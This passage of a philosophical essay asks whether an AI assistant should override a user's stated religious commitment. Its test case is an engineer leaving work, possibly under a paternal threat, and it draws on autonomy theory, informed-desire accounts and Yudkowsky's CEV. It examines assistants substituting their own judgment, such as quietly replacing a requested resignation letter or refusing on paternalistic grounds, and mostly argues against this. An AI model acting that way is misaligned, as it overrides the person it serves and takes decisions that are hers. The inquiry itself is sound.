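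In *Sex, Culture, and Justice* (2008), Clare Chambers argues that a person's choosing a disadvantage does not make it just if two conditions both hold. The choice must leave the person worse off than people who choose differently, and there must be identifiable pressures on people like her to make it. Social influence alone cannot condemn a choice, because Chambers accepts that society forms all choices.

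This helps with the difficulty that the engineer's love of her work also has social causes. Whatever pushed her towards engineering did not leave her poorer, whereas leaving paid work might, and her community may expect women in particular to leave. But Chambers is writing about justice, and much of her interest is in changing the norms and the disadvantages attached to them, which an assistant does not do by discounting one woman's choice.

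### Endorsing a life that other people control

The philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a Deferential Wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She wholeheartedly endorses all this, so by Frankfurt's test her deference is her own.

Many feminist philosophers think that a theory with this result has missed something. They have developed accounts of relational autonomy, in which people are socially formed, and relationships and social conditions can support or undermine self-government. Natalie Stoljar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these accounts, explains that relying on endorsement is a problem because a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the endorsement of it. John Christman responds by looking at how the desire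 developed. In his early version, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Benson objected that his student would pass this test, because the norms of beauty are so deeply ingrained that she would probably not have resisted them even if she had noticed herself absorbing them. Christman's later test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she came to have it.

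Marina Oshana avoids the problem by looking at the person's circumstances instead of her mind. In her view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". She also describes a woman under Taliban rule who may not earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children, and can travel only with a male relative's permission. Even if this woman endorses her way of life, Oshana denies that she governs it, because only other people's will keeps it in place. Conversely, a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison can be autonomous, because he now controls his own affairs.

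Oshana's account therefore gives an assistant reason to consider money, legal rights and the practical ability to leave, but no reason to treat a religious value as false. Catriona Mackenzie separates these opportunities from two other parts of autonomy: the skills needed to make decisions and the sense of being entitled to make them. The engineer may have the skills and the confidence but lose some of the opportunities when her salary stops. An assistant worried about this could suggest savings in her own name without doubting what she said about her faith.

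Critics reply that theories like Oshana's confuse governing oneself with choosing rightly and invite paternalism. Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that these theories lead to perverse conclusions when used to set limits on paternalism. Some defenders answer that saying someone lacks autonomy does not in itself disrespect her. This seems right, since saying that a hostage is not free does not insult her, but it does not settle what others may do when someone lacks autonomy.

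### From actual desires to corrected ones

An assistant that distrusts a stated commitment still needs another basis for acting. Informed-desire accounts of well-being offer one possible basis, starting from the idea that what is good for a person depends on her own desires. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that this idea is appealing because, if a person's good had no connection with what moves her, it would be unclear why she should take an interest in it.

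People often want things that would turn out badly for them. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Informed-desire theorists therefore correct desires before giving them authority. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing whether a desire would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He expected some desires acquired from parents or culture to fade.

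Peter Railton's version uses an adviser, *A*⁺, who is the person *A* with full knowledge of herself and her circumstances. Something is good for *A* if *A*⁺, thinking about *A*'s situation, would want *A* to want it. The distinction between *A* and *A*⁺ matters because they have different needs. If *A*⁺ speaks fluent Portuguese, she has no use for lessons, but she might well want *A* to take them.

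These accounts share a structure that an AI system could in principle follow. It starts with a person's actual desires, *D*, and applies specified corrections, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, to reach a corrected set:

*D*\* = *c*ₙ(… *c*₂(*c*₁(*D*)) …)

It then acts on *D*\*. In the engineer's case, one correction might supply facts about how hard it is to return to engineering after five years away. A second might remove her fear of losing her father's support, and a third might remove the influence of her upbringing. She might still want to resign after the first correction and want part-time work after the second, and no one knows what she would want after the third. The result depends on who chooses the corrections, as it does with Gabriel's corrective filter.

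### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent machine based on idealising the wishes of humankind as a whole. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. A helper who knows this could advise him, open the boxes so that he can look, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A.

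Yudkowsky's full definition has four main corrections. The machine works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The third correction covers cases in which someone disowns his motives. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says that he is protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The machine would then act where many people's corrected wishes strongly agree.

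He also measures how far a corrected wish lies from the actual person. At a short distance, she would readily agree with it once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, it would become obvious to her only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Telling the engineer about a pension rule she had overlooked would be a short-distance correction. Concluding that she would give up her faith after ten years of secular life would be a medium- or long-distance one.

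Yudkowsky's cautions mean that his view supports overriding people less than its name suggests. In ordinary life, he writes, people should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too fond of meddling. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He wanted even the machine to give distant or uncertain wishes more weight as warnings against an action than as instructions to act. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, an early version of the machine was not supposed to guess.

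He did think that different precautions apply to humans and to very powerful machines. An assistant fits awkwardly between the two. It has far less power than the machine he imagined, but it may know more than a friend would and can act for millions of people.

### Separating durable values from passing wants

Extrapolating people's values requires a model of those values. Edelman and colleagues propose models that give values an explicit structure, which they call thick models of value. Lists of preferences and free-form statements mix values with habits, slogans and addictions. A thick model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold.

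One version of this idea defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. These criteria describe what a person pays attention to when a choice is meaningful to her. If a user says she wants to live healthily, for instance, an assistant would find out whether she cares about vitality and joy in movement before trying to improve her blood test results. The proposal also allows a new value to count as an improvement from the person's own point of view if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, which distinguishes learning from drift under pressure.

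Edelman and colleagues describe a working example, Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some first gave answers such as that ChatGPT should tell her not to do it because of the Bible. On reflection, they considered whether she could consult trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged which values made someone wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments in a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

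That is encouraging about fairness, but less so about keeping commitments intact. A participant who cites the Bible may mean that scripture has authority whatever the girl's conscience suggests, which is a different and firmer idea than "connecting the choice to her faith and conscience". If the engineer said that a wife should put her household first, a similar interview might record "being present for the people I love" and leave out the religious duty. The method was also built to choose values for a group, and its success there does not show that an assistant can find the values of one person under pressure. Edelman and colleagues say that how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation is still an open question.

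### The argument from complicity

Another argument concerns the assistant's part in what happens to the engineer. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when Fred tells it to stop arguing and follow orders. He sees little moral difference between killing a man with such a genie and shooting him dead.

The argument also applies to coercion. Suppose the engineer's father did threaten to cut her off unless she gave up work. He cannot get what he wants alone, because someone has to word the letter, time the notice and make the budget balance. If the assistant does these tasks well, it helps him coerce her, despite having a record of the threat from an earlier conversation. The fact that the tasks are ordinary does not excuse the assistant, since coercion often works through ordinary paperwork. And because the same assistant serves many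 households, any controlling parent or partner could exploit a policy of never looking behind a request.

The charge that an assistant is complicit in coercion when it helps someone comply has merit, but not in every case. Someone who helps a mugging victim find her wallet is not the mugger's accomplice. When a person cannot remove a threat, complying may be her best option, and an assistant that refuses to help leaves her to face the threat alone. The charge is most serious when the assistant's help makes the coercion succeed or its effects hard to reverse, and weakest when she will suffer the penalty whatever the assistant does.

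Complicity is also a better reason to ask, warn or decline than to override. If the assistant drafted a request for unpaid leave instead of the resignation letter, it would stop serving the father, but it still would not be following the daughter's instructions.

### Removing a defect or installing a value

Any use of idealisation depends on a line between correcting a person's desires and giving her new ones. The philosopher David Enoch doubts that informed-desire theorists can justify correcting desires at all. Sobel reports that Enoch compares desires to a watch. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should adjust them, unless the theorist already has an answer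 in mind and adjusts them until they produce it.

An assistant could easily mistake its own opinion for the engineer's "real" preference if it keeps adding corrections until that preference turns out to be a career.

Sobel replies that correction is meant to give the person an accurate forecast of what each option would be like, which does not require knowing the answer in advance. To find someone's favourite ice cream, careful testers would clear her palate between flavours and vary their order, and they could do so without having any flavour in mind. The woman who wants her sweetheart wants a happy marriage that is not available. If she formed a desire with an accurate picture of the marriage, it would be, in Sobel's sense, more genuinely a desire for the thing itself.

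This is a good answer to Enoch, and it also limits what an assistant may correct. It supports telling the engineer what life on one income is like and how other women have fared when they tried to return to work, but not discounting the influence of her upbringing, because an upbringing is not a false belief about the life she is choosing.

Yet facts alone may not help the people whose cases motivated this position. The philosopher Susan Babbitt argues that the Deferential Wife would still choose deference if she had complete information, sound reasoning and a vivid imagination. Being inferior to men is part of her sense of who she is, and she would need something like a conversion to choose differently. The position therefore faces a dilemma, because weak corrections would not change her choice and any correction strong enough to change it would also change the person making it.

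Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes the related argument that to appreciate two very different lives fully, a fully informed adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer either. One of Rosati's examples, a choice between a religious and a secular life, is close to the engineer's. Whichever life a person picks, she will come to value some of its activities and experiences, so she is also choosing who to become. Norlin (1995), reviewing the argument, contrasts this with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, which leaves a person's tastes unchanged.

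Sobel himself raised a similar problem in 1994. Nobody can know what every possible first kiss would be like as a first kiss, because after one, the others are no longer first kisses. Murphy (1999) quotes him as saying that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Defenders can require less of the informed judge. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, not to an account based on everything she is capable of knowing. Gwern makes a similar reply to Sobel in *Against utilitarianism*, arguing that most of the difficulties disappear if the informed judge may make mistakes, as every real adviser does. A reader commenting on the same page proposes that when equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, those lives are incomparable.

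Under that proposal, the position would apply to fewer cases. If some informed versions of the engineer would stay at work and others would leave, there is no hidden answer for the assistant to act on, and no basis for overriding the choice she actually made.

### Whether a better-informed self has authority

Even if an assistant could work out what an engineer would want if she were fully informed, she could still ask why she should care. Norlin takes an example from Rosati's argument, in which a person freely tells her friends their faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, and will therefore care about their feelings, but the actual person may have no empathy. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate but must order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants it.

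Sobel thinks this worry is overdone. People in a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and nobody finds the desires they form from the answers threatening or alien. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, that already connects the ice cream to her, even though she doesn't want it now. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's ideals about who to be help motivate her, so an informed self that starts from those ideals is not a stranger to her.

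The restaurant example works because the visitor's palate stays the same. Years in a secular career could change what the engineer enjoys, and so could years of religious family life, so she might approve of whichever life she had lived. Beaulieu's reply is stronger, but here it favours the engineer's plan, because being a devout wife may be the ideal from which her informed self should start.

A more promising answer is to restrict the adviser. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what my informed self could reasonably want for me is limited by what it could reliably convey and justify to me. Yudkowsky's preference for short distances between friends has a similar effect. Without such a limit, idealisation is open to Isaiah Berlin's complaint that it lets rulers bully people in the name of their "real" selves.

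The method could also cause the damage it is meant to repair. Benson describes a woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her passionate temperament as mental instability. Her reasoning remains intact, but she stops seeing herself as competent to answer for her own conduct, and Benson concludes that she is no longer autonomous. A trusting user could lose her autonomy in the same way if an assistant kept telling her that her convictions were effects of pressure.

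### The engineer's corrected plan

Whether the position justifies discounting the engineer's plan to stop work depends on what her father threatened. If he threatened to cut her off for marrying the wrong man, she would still plan to stop work without that fear, and discounting the plan would be a plain mistake. If he threatened to cut her off unless she stopped work, a defender of the position has a serious case for not taking the plan at face value.

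In that second case, the most defensible version would correct only for the facts she lacks and for the fact that her father's support depends on her answer. It would not correct for her upbringing unless she wanted to discount that herself. Yudkowsky's rule is that the machine should ask whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what his volition recommends. The engineer would presumably say that her faith should count. Someone who holds a stronger view will answer that her upbringing taught her to say so, but then no reply she gave could show that the commitment should count.

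Suppose the engineer would probably prefer to keep working for a year if there were no threat. Yudkowsky's preference for warnings over instructions would support pointing out which steps are hard to reverse, and asking about the threat, before the assistant finishes the letter. The same preference would count against replacing the letter with a different one. Oshana's concern with practical control would support also asking about savings, professional registration and whose name is on the lease. These warnings and questions would reduce the risk of entrenchment, and the engineer could refuse any of them.

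The position is right that people under pressure sometimes hide their dissent, so the engineer's silence about the threat does not prove it harmless. But Yudkowsky imagined a machine with a detailed model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain. The engineer's assistant has only some job searches and one remark about her father. That is enough to justify asking her a question, but far too little to calculate what she would want without him.

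## The case for taking people at their word

Suppose the engineer's assistant concludes from her job searches that she would regret leaving work, and it is right. Arguments against overriding her that rely on the assistant's ignorance would then fail, but those about whose decision it is or what an override does to her would still apply. People who defend stated commitments often fail to separate these arguments, although refuting one may not refute the others.

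### Knowing best and having the right to decide

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended individual choice partly by pointing to its benefits. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, separates two of Mill's arguments. The first is that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. The second, which Feinberg calls the "moral muscles argument", is that people develop judgment only by using it, which requires the freedom to make even foolish choices. By the second argument, an assistant that quietly improved the engineer's plan would do her some harm even if the new plan were better, because she would lose practice in using her own judgment.

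Both arguments make her right to decide depend on the good it does her, so they allow exceptions where free choice clearly does more harm than good. Mill would have stopped a man from selling himself into slavery. The argument from knowledge is also weaker against an AI assistant that may have read years of her messages than against a Victorian official who knew nothing about her.

Feinberg leans towards a right that does not depend on benefit, modelled on the sovereignty of states. A government can take back the powers it grants to a region, but nobody grants a sovereign state its authority over its own territory. A person's "territory" includes her body, her privacy, her property and the critical decisions of her life. Feinberg's examples of those decisions include what career to enter, whether and whom to marry, and which church to join, and the engineer's plan involves all three. A person's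 choice settles such matters even when she chooses badly, because the life she puts at risk is her own.

Sovereignty of this kind does not come in degrees. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates it, as does a squadron of jets over the capital, though the jets do so more seriously. An assistant that slightly reduces the weight of a man's Sabbath rule when it ranks flats for him commits a small violation, like the fishing boat's. Feinberg advises liberals who find this too strict about seat belts to draw the boundary around critical life decisions instead of permitting small violations inside it. He also notes that a sovereign state may give away some of its sovereignty. By analogy, the engineer could choose a marriage in which she defers to her husband, though Mill's slavery case suggests a limit to how much she could give up.

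The engineer's choice also affects other people, so some might object that it is not hers alone. If every married woman in her community stops working, the next one will find it harder to continue. Feinberg follows Mill in asking whom a decision affects directly. He imagines a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening and rises fresh for work. The drinking saddens the man's colleagues and sets a bad example, but Feinberg considers such effects too remote to justify taking the decision away from him. The engineer's influence on other women is similarly remote. Her future children are a harder case, but an assistant that overrode her for their sake would no longer be acting in the name of her own values.

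A stronger reply accepts that autonomy matters for its own sake but denies that it always outweighs well-being. Some philosophers weigh the two case by case. This handles extreme cases better than sovereignty does, since a small interference seems justified if it prevents a large enough disaster. But leaving a career for a religious family life is not a disaster, and many people live that way contentedly. A philosopher who weighs both values would therefore need unusually strong evidence of harm before siding against her.

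### Substituting one judgment for another

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects mainly to the attitude behind paternalism rather than the harm it does. On her account, someone acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for another person's, on a matter within that person's legitimate control, because they consider their own judgment superior. They need not use force or even aim at the person's good. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) builds on this account and quotes her description of such conduct as an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency.

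This argument covers some cases that sovereignty leaves open. Feinberg holds that a patient who wants an operation has a right to it only if a surgeon is willing, so the engineer's sovereignty doesn't entitle her to help from an unwilling helper. For Shiffrin and Cholbi, the helper's reason for refusing matters. An assistant that declines to write the resignation letter because it thinks she ought to keep working replaces her judgment with its own, even though it has only refused to act. If it declines because it will not help her father carry out a threat, it is deciding about its own conduct. The argument from complicity can therefore justify an open refusal without any claim to know her real values.

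Cholbi also ranks paternalistic acts by how much they intrude on a person's agency. A friend who encourages thrift by refusing birthday presents intrudes less than one who secretly disables the advertisements on someone's computer. Interfering with a person's ends is generally worse than interfering with her means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first strong paternalism and the second weak paternalism. The engineer has told the assistant that her end is a religious married life. If it works for a different end in the name of her authentic values, it practises strong paternalism, because it must first overrule her about what her ends are. This can look like weak paternalism because the assistant claims to share her ends and correct only her means.

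Cholbi's account of paternalism as an insult can apply to software even if the software has no opinion of anyone. He compares paternalism to cruelty, which can be unintentional, and he treats the intrusion as basic and the insult as a result of it. The engineer would have lost control of her plan whether or not the machine had a low opinion of her.

The best reply to the charge that paternalism is insulting is that the paternalist's judgment sometimes is better, and acting kindly on that belief when it is true hardly seems insulting. Cholbi grants part of this. He regards paternalism as a powerful but not decisive objection, and says it would be remarkable if even enormous benefits could never outweigh it. But he still thinks respect requires deferring to people who reason imperfectly. That is persuasive for ordinary imperfection, because everyone reasons imperfectly and a stricter rule would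 leave nobody with authority over their own decisions. It is less persuasive when fear prevents someone from using her judgment at all.

### Berlin on the "real" self

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) distinguishes negative liberty, the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, being one's own master. He traces how the idea of positive liberty, which he thinks may have begun harmlessly, can become a defence of coercion.

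It begins with inner conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a driver whose craving for cigarettes sends him towards the tobacconist's when he has an important appointment elsewhere. Nobody is stopping him, yet he is not in control, because he would like to be rid of the craving. Someone then describes the conflict as one between two selves, a rational, far-sighted "real" self and an impulsive lower self.

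Next, the speaker decides what the real self wants. This may be happiness, duty, wisdom, or the purposes of a larger body such as a church or a nation, and it tends to be something the speaker already approves of. The speaker then claims that the person actually wants this, whatever she says. If she wants it, forcing it on her does not go against her will, and the speaker can describe the coercion as setting her free.

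Much of this argument is defensible. People have inner conflicts, and an outsider may correctly identify what someone would want if she understood more. Berlin even accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people toward goals they would pursue if they were more enlightened. The argument fails when it treats what a person would choose if she were different as what she actually chooses, which Berlin calls a "monstrous impersonation".

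The mistake is logical as well as political. Even if she would keep her job had she grown up elsewhere, it does not follow that she chooses to keep it. In the notation used earlier for idealisation, a career can be in the corrected set *D*\* without being in *D*, her actual desires. An assistant that replaces her resignation letter with a request for unpaid leave is therefore acting against her will and needs to justify doing so. It cannot claim her consent on the grounds that she would have agreed if she had grown up elsewhere.

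The philosopher Charles Taylor replied to Berlin that people can be wrong about their own purposes. An irrational fear may keep someone out of a career he wants, or spite may ruin a friendship he values, so he is not the final authority on what matters most to him. Taylor is right, and the smoker shows that a divided self isn't always a tyrant's invention. But the smoker disowns his craving, while the engineer has not disowned her faith. She could be mistaken about herself, but that doesn't make anyone else the authority on what matters to her. Taylor's reply does show that Berlin's argument is narrower than his admirers sometimes suppose. Berlin's argument rules out describing an override as the person's own choice, but it doesn't prove that every override is wrong.

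Berlin warns that people can enlarge the "real" self into a tribe or a church, then treat the group's single will as the will of each member. The engineer's father makes the same mistake as the assistant if he says that a true daughter of the community wants to keep house, whatever she tells people.

### Bargaining with custom

Outsiders may also misread the lives they want to correct. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two imaginary figures that recur in discussions of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows custom only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" follows it because she believes in it completely.

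The secluded Pirzadi women, who value veiling despite its drawbacks, fit neither description. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and they joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. But they also feel uncomfortable without it and care about their reputations. Some use it to slip away to the cinema with a friend while their husbands think they are at the bazaar.

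Narayan describes such women as bargaining with patriarchy. They choose a bundle of welcome and unwelcome things that they lack the power to separate. The engineer's job searches can be read in this light. Her bundle may contain her faith, her marriage, her family's affection and the end of her career. The searches may show that she would keep her job if she could also have everything else, but not that she would give up everything else for the job. If an assistant removes one item from the bundle, she may lose the others.

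Outsiders often cannot see what people would lose by giving up a commitment. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* cites Narayan's point that some of the veiled women depend on income from a shrine, and that this income depends on their being seen as pure. Closing the shrine in the name of their freedom would leave them poorer. This is a more specific version of Mill's argument that people know their own circumstances best. It holds up better against a well-informed assistant, because people in a subordinate position have reason to leave such considerations out of their messages.

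Narayan also writes about women she knew in India who yielded to strong pressure to accept arranged marriages. She thinks some of them had a realistic sense of what they were accepting and why. She suggests that people may think more clearly about obvious pressure than about subtle pressure. If so, an assistant that treats every visible sign of pressure as a reason for doubt may doubt the wrong people. The engineer, who can name her father's threat, might understand her situation better than a colleague who has never asked why he works every weekend.

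Narayan writes about coercion by the state. She compares compulsory unveiling to a policy that lets police chase women and scrub off their make-up, and she favours education, employment and legal rights that widen women's options. She proposes her undemanding test of autonomy as a protection against such force. A choice can pass the test even if it was the woman's only morally acceptable option. The test does not imply that a private adviser should keep quiet about the downsides of a choice. It gives much stronger grounds for objecting to an assistant that removes options than to one that adds them.

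### Piety as something a person does

The women in Narayan's account keep some distance from the customs they follow. Other women embrace a demanding religious discipline wholeheartedly, and outsiders find their choices harder to explain. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that some Western feminists have attributed such choices to "false consciousness" or adaptive preferences.

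The anthropologist Saba Mahmood challenged this explanation after studying a movement of women who met in Cairo's mosques in the 1990s to learn scripture and become more pious. She objected to the assumption that such women, if free, would naturally reject the traditions they were studying. Many of the women were working to acquire feelings they did not yet have. A woman who did not feel modest would dress and behave modestly until the feeling came. Mahmood compared this to a pianist who submits to years of drill under a teacher to be able to play. She concluded that agency includes the capacity to live up to norms as well as to resist them.

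This is a problem for anyone who discounts a value because of its origin. A woman's modesty is not foreign to her just because religious practice produced it, since producing it was the purpose of the practice. If the engineer has spent years training herself to put her household first, an assistant that discounts the influence of religious training on her values also discounts her own work in forming them.

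But the same skill can also help someone endure a bad situation. A wife who trains herself to be patient with a violent husband is also exercising agency, but her success does not show that she would refuse a safe way out. Mahmood's account explains how a person can actively shape her own submission, but it is little help in deciding when to worry about it.

Some feminists have concluded that recognising such agency means keeping silent about oppression. *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women’s Power* (Khader, 2017) rejects that conclusion and sets out a position that avoids relativism. One can consistently say that a woman has good reasons for what she does and that nobody should have put her in a position where those were her best reasons.

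### Whose choices lose their authority

Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* criticizes theories like Oshana's, which make acceptable social conditions part of what autonomy is. If autonomy entitles people to run their own lives, and oppression by definition reduces autonomy, then these theories, though meant to condemn domination, give oppressed people a weaker claim to run their own lives than their oppressors have.

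The usual objection to coercing someone, that it violates her autonomy, is also much weaker if she already had little autonomy. On such a theory, coercion might even increase her autonomy by forcing better options on her. It is also easy to miss what she loses. Khader imagines Lydia, an attorney and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, dresses expensively and acts agreeably because her profession rewards it. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy all this. A reform that ended it might give her more options, but it would also take away something she cares about. If options are simply part of autonomy, the gain seems to cancel the loss, and nobody has a reason to record the loss.

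An assistant that applied such a theory to its users would give less weight to people's word the worse off they seemed. It would help a wealthy man who said he was leaving his job to look after his children make a plan, but it would question whether a poor woman from a strict community who said the same really meant it. The woman may face more danger, which is a reason for concern, but she would also have a harder time than the man getting the assistant to accept her decisions.

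Oshana defends the theory by saying that bad conditions diminish people's autonomy and that a concept describing this has no effect on those people. Khader replies that theorists can choose among reasonable concepts and should consider how others will use them. Natalie Stoljar also defends the theory, saying that it supports giving women the freedom to do otherwise without forcing them to use that freedom. Khader answers that compulsion is sometimes the easiest way to secure an opportunity, as when compulsory vaccination gives people the opportunity to avoid rubella.

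The most promising defence is Mackenzie's division of autonomy into separate parts, which *Relational autonomy* also uses. Khader objects that this division provides no rule for which part should prevail when someone wants to impose opportunities on a woman who refuses them. She is right that the theory needs one, but an assistant could adopt a rule before philosophers have justified it. It could suggest ways to protect the engineer's opportunities and let her judgment prevail if she was not interested.

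### The rational agent inside the person

Some economists deny that there is always a hidden preference for an adviser to find. Behavioural research has shown that people's preferences can change with context, contrary to what traditional economics assumes. Diners, for instance, may choose cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria and fruit when the cake is at the back. A common response is to treat the variation as a mistake and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly.

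Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification. They argue that it pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the agent has consistent preferences, but errors in the shell keep the person from acting on them. Psychologists' plentiful evidence about these errors is not evidence that such an agent exists.

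Infante and colleagues test the picture by imagining a diner with unlimited powers of reasoning. He might still feel more like eating cake when he can see it. He has made no error of logic or fact, so correcting errors will not reveal whether he "really" prefers cake or fruit. The engineer may be similar. At the office, with a difficult problem to solve, she wants to stay an engineer, and at home on a holy day she wants the life she has planned. An assistant that treats what she wants at the office as genuine and the other wish as a distortion is choosing between two of her moods. There may be no fact about which is genuine, and if so, the assistant could not guess right even by luck.

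The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a form of preference-based welfare economics against this critique. In *On the Econ within*, their reply to him, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* answers the critique more directly, arguing that purification can do without an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together. If the engineer said that she wanted to keep her professional registration but also planned to let it lapse, an assistant could point out the conflict without supposing that there was another agent inside her.

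This supports modest corrections but not the larger ones, because consistency alone cannot determine whether the engineer should give up her ambition or her plan. The economists' critique also doesn't apply to removing a threat, which is different from purifying a preference. If the father withdrew his threat and the woman then decided to keep working, she would have made an ordinary choice in better circumstances, and nobody would need to imagine a rational agent inside her.

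### When coercion has produced the words

The most serious objection to taking people at their word is that someone else may have dictated what they say. Feinberg's comparison with states illustrates the problem. International law treats a treaty as void if one state obtained it by threatening another with unlawful force, and recognising a puppet government does not respect the occupied nation. Similarly, if the engineer's father dictated her message, an assistant that follows it defers to him. Shiffrin's argument supports the same conclusion, since the father has already substituted his judgment for hers. Even Narayan's undemanding test excludes outright coercion.

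Anti-paternalists want to protect a person's choices, and they treat what she says only as evidence of what she has chosen. Coercion can make that evidence unreliable, so they can't dismiss worries about coercion as paternalism in disguise.

Deferring to a group is even more dangerous. Families share accounts and devices, and an instruction such as "we don't discuss careers with our daughters" may express a family's agreement or one man's decision. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that most cultures disadvantage women and that granting rights to a cultural group can strengthen those who already hold power within it. Berlin makes the more general point that freedom for the strong can destroy the weak. Khader opposes paternalism, but she agrees with feminists who say that a fixation on non-interference has protected men's interests at women's expense.

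The position can answer this objection if it applies strictly to individuals. The engineer has authority over her own life and her father does not, even though she belongs to his household. An assistant that took her at her word would follow her instructions over his wherever they conflicted. This answer is sound in principle, but it works only if she can speak to the assistant without him.

When coercion makes a treaty void, the decision returns to the nation that signed it, and the friendly power that exposes the threat gains no right to draft a new one. In the same way, the engineer's coerced statement may have no authority, but that does not give authority to the assistant's guess.

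Overriding a coerced person can also endanger her, since complying may be her best option. For example, a friend might secretly hold back a shopkeeper's protection money because the shopkeeper doesn't really want to pay it. The friend is right that the shopkeeper wouldn't want to pay if there were no gangsters, but the shopkeeper should still pay while they are threatening him.

### The engineer taken at her word

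If the father's threat had nothing to do with her job, the assistant should write the plan the engineer asked for, including the resignation letter. It can still tell her that living on one income is risky. Mill objected to compelling people, but not to reasoning or even pleading with them. The assistant must not fill half the plan with routes back to engineering or treat her religious reasons as symptoms.

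If her father threatened to cut her off unless she gave up work, defenders of the position could reasonably disagree. Some might hold that the threat amounts to coercion, so her request no longer settles the matter. Others might say that he has forced a cruel choice on her and she has decided to give up her career to avoid being cut off, which is a bargain of the kind Narayan describes.

Neither reading would justify sending her a request for unpaid leave in place of the letter. The arguments from sovereignty, respect and Berlin's logic are all reasons against that substitution, even if the assistant has predicted her regret correctly. They are much weaker objections to asking her about the threat, because that leaves the decision with her.

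An assistant that took every request at face value would never ask that question. The engineer would have to mention the threat herself, perhaps on a device her father can read. If she wanted to keep her job but was afraid to say so, the assistant would still write her resignation letter.

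## The case for helping people examine their own commitments

The intermediate position allows an assistant to ask the engineer about her father's threat, as long as it leaves the decision with her. The assistant may give her information, raise a doubt or ask a question, and must then help with what she decides. It may also predict that she would keep her job if she thought about it for longer, and let that prediction influence what it mentions. But it must not write the plan as though she had already changed her mind.

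This holds even if the prediction is accurate. After thirty years of marriage, a woman may be almost certain how her husband will vote, but she isn't allowed to fill in his ballot. He might surprise her, and even if he doesn't, the vote counts only because he casts it. Reflection is similar when a person's wishes are unsettled. The engineer might work out how much her job matters to her compared with her household while thinking it over, and until she does, there may be no answer to predict.

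### Checking a choice and then standing aside

The position's procedure comes from soft paternalism, which Feinberg developed most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986). He argued that the state may stop an adult from harming himself only when his conduct is substantially involuntary, or for just long enough to find out whether it is. If the choice is voluntary, officials must let him go ahead, however foolish they think he is.

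On Feinberg's model, a choice is fully voluntary only if the person is competent, knows the relevant facts, is free from threats and manipulation, and is not exhausted, drunk or in a rage. Hardly any real choice meets every condition, so Feinberg asked whether a choice is voluntary enough for what is at stake. The greater the risk and the harder the harm is to reverse, the more voluntary the choice has to be. Tiredness is no reason to question a man's choice of dessert, but a solicitor might reasonably ask a tired client to sleep on it before he signs away his house.

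An assistant has some reason to ask the engineer about her plan, because her father made a threat, she has not said why he made it, and she might find it hard to resume her career later. A question is far milder than the laws Feinberg had in mind. If she answered that the threat was about her choice of husband, that would be enough, and the assistant should not question her again over next month's household budget.

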